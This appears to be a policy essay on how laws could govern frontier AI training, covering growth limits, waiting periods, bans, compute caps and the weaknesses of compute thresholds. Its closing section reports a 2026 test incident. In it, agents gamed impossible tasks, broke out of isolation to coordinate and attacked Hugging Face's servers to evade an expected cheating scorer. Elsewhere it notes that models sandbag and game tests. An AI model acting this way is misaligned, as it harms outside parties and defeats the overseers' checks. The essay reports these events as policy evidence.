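A bound on inputs could restrict how much a company increases its compute from one run to the next. Suppose the largest run of 2026 uses 4 × 10^27 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run two years later would use 10^29 FLOP. If CAISI allowed compute per run only to double each year, that run would use 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, about a sixth as much. A company can plan for such a limit and know in advance whether it complies. However, it could still make faster progress by finding better methods.

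A bound on capabilities also covers better training methods, because it restricts what the resulting model can do. It requires a measure of capability that everyone accepts and companies cannot manipulate. A developer could, for example, keep a model's scores low on the official tests while improving the model at work the tests leave out. Under the draft's wording, a company would specify its own bound, so the strength of the limit would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject a loose one.

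CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. On that reading, it would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Both powers would probably take 18 months to come into force.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known proposal for a speed limit in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that investment in safety is no longer enough by itself and that capability must advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with his call. Employees of AI companies had made a similar appeal in a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". President Trump dismissed the executives'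 calls and described the idea that AI will take over the world as a "hoax".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the argument into an outline for legislation. It would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes its five principles in detail:

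- Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and again when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They publish serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved outside body tests the models and audits the company. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can stop its release, its internal use or its training, through a clear procedure.
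- Independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.
- After a large advance in capability, the company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses the new model to improve the next one. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
- A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security. If it does not, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

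This goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic circulated six weeks earlier. Under the October draft, only a judge could halt a model, and only if mass harm were imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that had complied with every AI rule could still be liable for careless harm.

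The waiting period directly targets recursive self-improvement. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build each generation of models and cannot start until the previous generation can be used to help. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 270 days and reduces the number of generations per year by a third. If automated research then cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 120 days and reduces the number by three quarters. However fast the research becomes, a developer can complete at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

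These figures are upper limits on the slowdown, since staff and older models can keep working during the wait. The wait would therefore slow research only slightly while people do most of it, but a great deal once AI systems do. It would give human researchers time to study how the new model behaves before it shapes its successor. Anthropic is itself trying out a 14-day wait.

A developer could try to avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several, each too small to trigger it. The agency would need a rule that adds up gains over time. It would also have to decide which uses count as improving the next model. For example, an engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training software is using it to improve the next one, if only slightly.

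In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's first three principles but doubts that they would bind an unwilling company. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that a determined developer could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's law that is separate from its own policy. He also says that evaluators inside the companies have not received full employee-like access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. His objections also matter for the waiting period, since outsiders can use the extra time well only if the company shows them the model.

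The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, favours conditional pacing. A conditional rule slows development only once a stated condition holds, such as a particular test result or a rival country's agreement to do the same. Amodei's fifth principle is conditional because it doesn't affect a company whose safety work has kept up with its models. The fixed wait applies after every large advance, however safe the model appears. A conditional rule avoids needless delay, but it depends on someone detecting the condition in time. A fixed wait gives evaluators time to look for problems that nobody has thought to test for.

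### Pauses and bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, they propose a temporary pause and a permanent ban.

The pause on "advanced AI development" would end once a new federal regulator is running and has established clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Congress and the executive branch would control how long the pause lasts, because the regulator needs a budget, staff and rules before companies can resume. They could set up the agency quickly if they wanted development to continue, or leave it unfinished for years if they opposed development.

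Under the ban, no person or company could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and the summary mentions no safety test that would make it legal. A cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", and an individual up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

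Reports date the bill to either 3 or 23 September. WLRN reported on 16 September that Sanders and Casar had announced their plan on 3 September but had not yet formally introduced a bill. The 23 September date must therefore refer to a later step, most likely the introduction.

Casar replied to Amodei's November outline by saying that the country must ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, another Democrat, has a separate bill on self-improving AI. A restriction on self-improving AI would apply to how a company builds its models. An inspector could in principle check compliance during development by looking at how much of the research AI systems do and who approves their work. The hard part is deciding what to prohibit, since developers already use AI to write code and run experiments.

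### Defining a forbidden model before it exists

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by what a system can do. The term covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither part of the definition mentions compute. Amodei's safety standards and one of SAFE's two kinds of growth limit also depend on capability.

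Defining the target by capability makes sense because people worry about what a model can do, and a large run may produce a harmless model, such as one that only predicts the weather. A capability rule also still covers equally capable models when developers learn to train them with less compute.

However, nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained. Before a run starts, Northmere can calculate the compute closely enough to tell whether the run would exceed 10^26 FLOP. It can also predict fairly well how accurately the model will guess the next token. Particular skills are harder to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper that supplied the first section's GPT-3 figures, described tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Post-training then adds skills that depend on choices the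 company may not yet have made.

This causes particular trouble for a criminal ban. Suppose Northmere's lawyers have to advise whether its next run is legal under the Sanders–Casar definition. They must guess whether the finished model will match human performance on a broad range of tasks, and whether a court would consider the range broad enough. A loose reading might already cover some models on sale, while a strict one might exclude a system that outperforms people at everything except a few unusual tasks. If the lawyers wrongly approve the run, the forbidden system will already exist by the time anyone finds out. The agency could supervise its destruction, but that would be too late if someone had stolen the weights or the system had copied itself elsewhere.

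Regulators could reduce the problem by testing a model several times during training and stopping the run if its scores approach a limit. They would need a safety margin, because capability can rise between tests and post-training can raise it further. Sanders and Casar's pause would also help, since their regulator would have to write its review procedures before advanced development resumed. It could use the pause to choose measurable stand-ins for superintelligence, and compute would be an obvious candidate.

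The FRONTIER Act already combines the two methods, using compute to determine which companies it covers and capability tests to determine what they must do. The original bill applies above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes its obligations as depending on what a system can do. This combination works for a rule that imposes duties, but it works less well for a prohibition, which has to settle before training whether the run may go ahead.

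### International caps

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz answers that the first reason applies to a pause by one country or company, and asks whether Amodei would accept a pause that included everyone. Amodei's other two reasons would still apply to such a pause, but their strength depends on how large the benefits and dangers are.

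A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a pause of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use current AI applications that are safe. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The group concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

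Other proposals set the limit as high as 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, suggested that figure in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, along with a limit on how fast a system may compute while running. The table compares the treaty figures with existing legal thresholds. Its costs again use Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip rental prices and efficiency.

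| Training compute | Approximate cost of the run | Where the figure appears | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $12,000 to $56,000 | Monitoring begins under Scher and colleagues' agreement | About a thirtieth of GPT-3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.2 million to $5.6 million | Prohibition begins under the same agreement | Three times GPT-3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $12 million to $56 million | EU presumption of systemic risk | Roughly DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
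| 10^26 FLOP | $120 million to $560 million | California's law and the original FRONTIER Act | Between two and three times Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion | Aguirre's cap | Twice Grok 4 |

A cap of 10^24 would therefore forbid repeating the training run of any leading model from the past few years, including DeepSeek's. It would also restrict universities and small companies, which can afford to spend a few million dollars on a run. A cap of 10^27 would affect only a handful of developers. It was above every known run when Aguirre proposed it, but if training compute has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 has passed it.

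The gap between the figures comes from different premises, and a short calculation helps to separate them. Let D be the training compute needed to produce a dangerous model with today's methods. As methods improve, the same model needs less. If the requirement falls by a factor e each year, then after T years it is D / e^T. A cap that must hold for T years without revision should therefore satisfy:

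cap ≤ D / (m × e^T)

where m is a safety margin in case the estimate of D is too high.

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 10^28 FLOP, that methods improve threefold a year and that there is no margin. A cap that governments will revise after two years can then be as high as 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, but one that has to last ten years can be no higher than 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The first cap is more than 6,000 times the second, although both assume the same models are dangerous.

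If restrictions on research held improvements in method to 20% a year, the ten-year cap could be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. This is why Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as compute, and why they warn that progress in methods could undermine their agreement. Their cap is still very low. That makes sense for people who think that others will evade the research ban, or that a dangerous model might need far less than 10^28 FLOP. It also fits their view of the stakes. If one mistake could cause extinction, a hundredfold or thousandfold safety margin seems worth the models that the world would give up.

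Aguirre, by contrast, worries most about systems that combine great intelligence with generality and the ability to act on their own, and he wants people to keep the benefits of powerful AI tools. The cap would therefore have to sit above the useful systems of the time and below the ones he fears. Because the gap between the two is so small, governments would have to lower the cap as methods improved, or it would soon permit the systems he wants to prevent.

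Someone who accepts Amodei's premises would prefer a limit on growth or a waiting period to a permanent cap on the size of training runs. If companies can make each generation of models safe given enough time, a rule needs only to limit how quickly one generation follows another. A permanent cap would forbid a large model even after its developer had shown that it was safe.

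## Is training compute a good measure of what to regulate?

A cap on training compute makes sense only if the size of a run is a fair guide to how dangerous the model will be. Reporting laws rely on the same assumption, though less heavily. Nobody can measure danger directly, so lawmakers use compute as a proxy, since they can measure it and it tends to rise with danger.

### Heim and Koessler's argument

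In 2024, Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for using training compute as a proxy when deciding what to regulate. They argue mainly that training compute correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training, that outsiders can check it, and that a compute threshold spares small developers.

The first premise combines several claims. More compute reduces a model's loss, the error in its predictions of the next token, regularly enough that researchers describe the relationship with formulas called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more skilled. More skilled models give more help to people who misuse them, and more people come to depend on them. None of these relationships is exact. Skills sometimes improve suddenly, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of these, still larger models did better again. The relationship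 between skill and harm is the weakest, because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Compute predicts a model's skill fairly well while training methods stay the same. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, uses Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models to show how benchmark scores rise with compute alone. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta released them within eight months, too short a time for methods to change much. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, scored at least as well as that pattern predicts. This is one person's analysis of benchmark scores, but it suggests that extra pretraining was still improving models in early 2025.

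The second premise is the strongest: developers can estimate compute before training, when they have no model to test.

It is hard to decide what counts as training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists several difficult cases. When a run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. It is also unclear whether a developer should count the compute that one model uses to write training data for another. If a model keeps learning after release, its training total keeps growing. Legislators can settle these questions, but different states may settle them differently, and a developer close to the threshold will prefer whichever interpretation keeps it below.

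Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on which compute is counted. By the rule of thumb in the first section, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Under the preamble to the AI Act, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data count as well. If DeepSeek used more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP on these, about 3% of the pretraining total, the model exceeds the threshold. It would stay below the threshold if regulators counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler advise.

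On the third premise, Heim and Koessler note that a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or designs, whereas a capability test requires access to the model. But a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to observe its use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, notes that checking training compute may require someone to monitor the machines. It also uses an earlier New York AI policy to warn that a rule can achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them. Estimating compute from a finished model's benchmark scores is too imprecise to replace monitoring. Given the average error in Epoch AI's estimates, a run estimated at 10^26 FLOP could easily have been half or twice that size.

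The fourth premise was true when Heim and Koessler wrote, but it becomes less true every year if the threshold stays fixed. They estimated that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental prices. Few universities or start-ups could pay that. However, the amount of computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26, with more models passing each threshold every year than the year before.

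Regulators can raise the threshold as this happens. Heim and Koessler suggest that a law could set it automatically, for example at a tenth of the largest run to date. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the threshold would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026. This would keep the list of regulated companies short, but each increase would exempt models that had needed scrutiny a year or two earlier, even though their capabilities had not become any safer.

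### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

Better training methods create the opposite pressure, to lower the threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports regulating compute, says that progress in hardware and software will "erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms". How long a threshold lasts depends on how fast this happens, and published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about 20.

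The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They start from a scaling law for the loss L of a model with N parameters and K training tokens:

L = E + A / N^α + B / K^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and K grow. Ho and colleagues then treat better methods as though they made the model and the data larger than they are:

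effective N = N × exp(g × years), effective K = K × exp(h × years)

Here g and h are yearly rates of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate from published models. After one year, a developer can reach the same loss with N smaller by a factor of exp(g) and K smaller by a factor of exp(h). Pretraining compute is proportional to N × K, so the compute required falls by a factor of exp(g + h), which is the yearly factor written as e in the previous section. Ho and colleagues found it to be about 3 for 2012 to 2023.

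*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, cites two other estimates close to this. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found about threefold by tracking the falling price of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an executive's guess, a price trend and a fitted scaling law measure different things.

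Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range, estimating that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, and that algorithms may contribute less than the usual name, "algorithmic progress", implies.

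MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. MIRI researchers also proposed the 10^24 cap. The post fits a line to the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

To see what these rates mean for a law, take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. After t years it needs 10^26 / e^t. Setting that equal to 10^25 and solving gives:

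t = log 10 / log e

| Yearly fall in compute (e) | Where the rate comes from | Time until 10^26 becomes 10^25 | Time until 10^26 becomes 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | A middle value for Epoch AI's "several times" | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's "possibly ten times" | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 16 | MIRI, low estimate | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
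| 60 | MIRI, high estimate | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 has a dangerous skill, another developer could produce that skill with less compute than the EU's threshold by the middle of 2027 on the fastest estimate, or by early 2029 on the slowest.

The estimates of 3 and 60 differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Ho and colleagues measured pretraining alone, over a period that ended before reasoning models appeared, and judged models by how well they predict text. The MIRI estimate includes post-training and is based on models' capabilities. It also covers only the most efficient models, which will improve faster than typical ones if developers are competing on efficiency. Some of the increase may not be real, because later developers have had more chance to tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions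 leak into training data over time.

Catching up with a capability also differs from discovering it, because a follower knows it is possible, can read about how others did it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The faster rates are therefore useful for estimating how soon a known danger will spread to developers below a threshold. They are less useful for estimating how much compute the first dangerous model will need, because its developer has nobody to copy.

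Other evidence also suggests that developers catch up with the frontier quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. That is between 1/200 and 1/100 of the post's estimate for GPT-4.5, and less than a third of the EU's threshold.

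A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time, while the compute needed for a given dangerous skill falls below it. Heim and Koessler recognise that lowering the threshold as methods improve would keep the skill covered, but would also bring in universities and start-ups.

### Hooker's critique and what came after

In 2024 Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, published a well-known critique of compute thresholds. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that thresholds fixed in law were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). One of her main reasons was that developers can improve a model's performance when they run it, without training it further. At the time, President Biden's reporting order was in force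 and California's legislature was debating SB 1047. Both measures used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds were for, since the American and European rules used them mainly to decide which models to examine. They also expected any weakening of the link to be gradual. They wrote that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but were unlikely to let a small model match models several generations larger. They suggested that regulators allow a roughly tenfold safety margin.

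That September, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1 beat every other frontier model in mathematics and programming by a wide margin. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects. o1-mini almost certainly took too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. Other developers soon copied the method. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, up from the usual 1%.

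GPT-5 then broke the pattern of ever larger runs. Each earlier GPT release had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. Instead, OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, so GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had been dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

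Caputo (2025) foresaw the legal problem that January in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He argued that if developers ran short of text and turned to other methods, laws built around pretraining would become less effective just as the new methods created new dangers. He also expected more companies to reach the frontier, so regulators could no longer rely on knowing who the few leaders were.

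The link between training compute and capability weakened in the way Hooker predicted, and sooner than Heim and Koessler expected, but it still exists. GPT-5 was one release, and Epoch AI expected its successor to use more compute than GPT-4.5. There is no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra to confirm this. The o1 and GPT-5 releases weaken the case for counting only pretraining compute. California's law already counts reinforcement learning as well, which deals with much of this problem but doesn't address the compute a model uses after training.

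### Inference, distillation and small specialised models

Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra compute at inference could make training thresholds ineffective, because a model below the threshold may perform like one above it. Regulators could not watch for this extra compute, because the computations can be too small. A model with 50 billion active parameters, about as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performs roughly 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP. If a user lets it use 10,000 times as much on one difficult problem, the total is 10^18 FLOP, which a single A100 chip at full speed can perform in less than an hour.

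Extra inference compute does not always help. Ord doubts that anyone could make good use of 100,000 times the normal amount on a model like GPT-4, because performance levels off until researchers find better ways to use the compute. But he also reproduces results in which performance kept rising as compute increased 10,000-fold. Ansari suggests that a skill needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one system might need only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute for dangerous skills.

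Adding inference to the threshold would not solve the problem. The total would then depend on how each customer used the model, as Ord points out, so the developer could not know it in advance. It would also mostly measure the model's popularity, since inference uses about four times as much compute as training, according to a report cited in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Answering a billion simple questions does not make a model more dangerous. Ord considers a second, lower training threshold alongside the one at 10^26 as one possible fix.

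Distillation also breaks the link between compute and capability, because the small model gains skills that somebody else's compute produced. Suppose Northmere, the invented company whose large run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses the resulting model to write a trillion tokens of worked answers. If the model has 500 billion active parameters, this takes about 10^24 FLOP. Another company buys the answers and uses them to train a small model on 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the second company has to count the compute that produced the answers, its total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold and far below California's. Yet its model learned from one whose training run used twenty times the European threshold. Counting Northmere's original run as well would put the small model above both thresholds, but it would also make thousands of harmless small models count as frontier models.

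Some models are dangerous because of what they specialise in. Biological design tools, which predict the structure of proteins or propose new ones, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. Data quality matters much more, and researchers have not established reliable scaling laws for these tools. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and by mid-2024 outside researchers had estimated that one model met it. At the chip rental prices and efficiencies used earlier, a run of that size costs between $120,000 and $560,000, which many laboratories can afford. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology at all. A rule about the data, or about who may use the finished tool, would address the danger more directly.

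### Other ways to decide whom a law covers

Training compute is only a rough guide to what to regulate. Lawmakers could use another measure, but each alternative also misses something, and most become usable later than compute does.

| Trigger | When a regulator can first apply it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | Gains from better methods, inference and distillation; small specialised models |
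| Capability tests | Partway through training at the earliest | Dangers that nobody tests for, and skills that stay hidden during the test |
| Research spending | Before training, from the company's budget | Small companies that catch up cheaply |
| Revenue | After the company has begun to sell something | Well-funded companies with no product yet |
| Number of users | After release | Internal use, stolen weights and open models whose users nobody can count |

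Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, which is why the California Report finds them promising. But testers can rarely prove that a model lacks a skill, because a slightly different prompt may bring it out. Developers can game the official test, and some models may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if tests decided whom the law covers, a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous skills, since finding one would bring it under regulation. Somebody would also have to test every new model, including the thousands that plainly pose no danger.

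Effective compute is an attempt to combine the two measures. It adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in method by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to perform as well. But researchers do not agree on which measure of performance to use, and nobody can calculate it until the model exists. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but advise against it for regulation.

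Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the institution because its products change constantly and one careless decision can quickly make a sound product risky. Drug regulators can approve products individually because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

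Regulating companies rather than models can address dangers that no threshold for models can. For example, a company might let a rival state steal a new training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. This approach also avoids arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report regularly on everything it is building. Such a rule could have covered the maker of o1-mini however large that model's training run was.

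A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They admit that regulating large companies would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and they have no very good answer for small developers. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a small company that built a hugely influential model. They also object that general measures of company size cover large firms that are only experimenting with AI, but a trigger that counts only spending on AI research largely avoids this problem.

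Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a company could raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model for its own use before it earned anything. User numbers are a suitable measure for harms that grow with use, such as bias or dependence on AI advice. The EU may consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. But some dangers can appear during training, before the model has any users to count.

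Lawmakers can also combine triggers, as California did with compute and revenue. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest one test for general capability and others for dangers in particular areas such as biology, with any one test enough to cover a model. They would also consider letting expert officials quickly exempt models that a test covers by mistake.

### Why a rough measure suits disclosure better than caps

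Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to most of these complaints. A threshold only has to produce a short list of models to examine, early and with little effort; it doesn't have to determine which ones are dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written a month after the SB 1047 veto, proposed two steps on this basis: test every model above the line, then restrict only those that the tests show to be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar but less favorable conclusion. They advise against using training compute alone and say that, if regulators use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. They also want regulators to be able to change both the threshold and the measure it is based on.

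The reply works because mistakes do little harm when the only duties are to report and test. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to write some documents and run some tests, and in Europe the developer can argue that the model is an exception. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. A licence can follow the same principle if regulators use compute only to determine who must apply, and grant permission based on test results.

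A cap on training compute applies without any further check of whether a model is dangerous, so it bans harmless models above the limit and allows dangerous ones below it. Regulators therefore need to know how much compute a dangerous model requires and how fast that amount is falling, the two things the evidence leaves most uncertain.

Under the previous section's formula, the cap depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Suppose again that a dangerous model needs 10^28 FLOP with today's methods and that governments will not revise the cap for two years. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap can be 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the size of Grok 4's run. If they improve 16-fold a year, it must be 3.9 × 10^25, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B's run. At 60-fold, it must be 2.8 × 10^24, which would forbid a repeat of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's run. The highest cap is 400 times the lowest,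 and the difference comes only from which published rate the negotiators believe. The lower rates may be the better guide here, since a cap aims to stop the first dangerous model, but a treaty that relied on them would fail if methods improved faster.

Supporters of a pause choose compute knowing that it is a crude measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a worldwide "pause button", argues that tests cannot be the main trigger because they cannot account for every danger an advanced system might pose. Compute at least gives officials a number they can act on before training starts. The plan accepts that better methods would soon make any fixed limit out of date, and proposes that a panel of experts revise it regularly. Regular revision would shorten the period over which errors build up, but a panel that met once a year would have to cut the limit to a third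 of its previous level each time on Ho and colleagues' estimate, and to a sixteenth or less on MIRI's.

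## Which risks would rules on training runs reduce?

A rule on training can reduce a harm only if the harm depends on whether, when or how somebody trains a model. After training a model, the developer usually tests it, starts using it internally and releases it, and then customers put it to work. Some harms can occur during training, while others also require someone to act later, such as a criminal with a laboratory or an employer who wants to cut staff. The later a harm arises in this sequence, the more chances there are to prevent it without changing the training run.

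The risks a rule reduces also depend on its type. A cap or a ban prevents a model from being built, and a speed limit delays it. A condition on training, such as a duty to isolate the run from the internet, changes how the company handles the model during training without changing the schedule.

### Loss of control before release

An AI agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. Developers run agents both in training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt tasks, and in testing. A model that can break into computers can therefore do damage months before its release, or even if it is never released. Four incidents from 2026 show how this happens.

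The most serious incident took place in July, when OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

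METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a shared channel and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

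METR concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. METR's account is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

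According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

A licence for release would not have applied, because nobody was releasing the prototype. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute cap would have prevented the attack only if it had been low enough to forbid both models, and a regulator who knew only the size of the run would have seen nothing unusual. The prototype differed in its post-training, which aimed to make it persistent and good at working with other agents. OpenAI reviewed one of the prototype's training runs and found that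 attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more frequent as the run went on. Some of these attempts had earned reward, which encouraged more of them.

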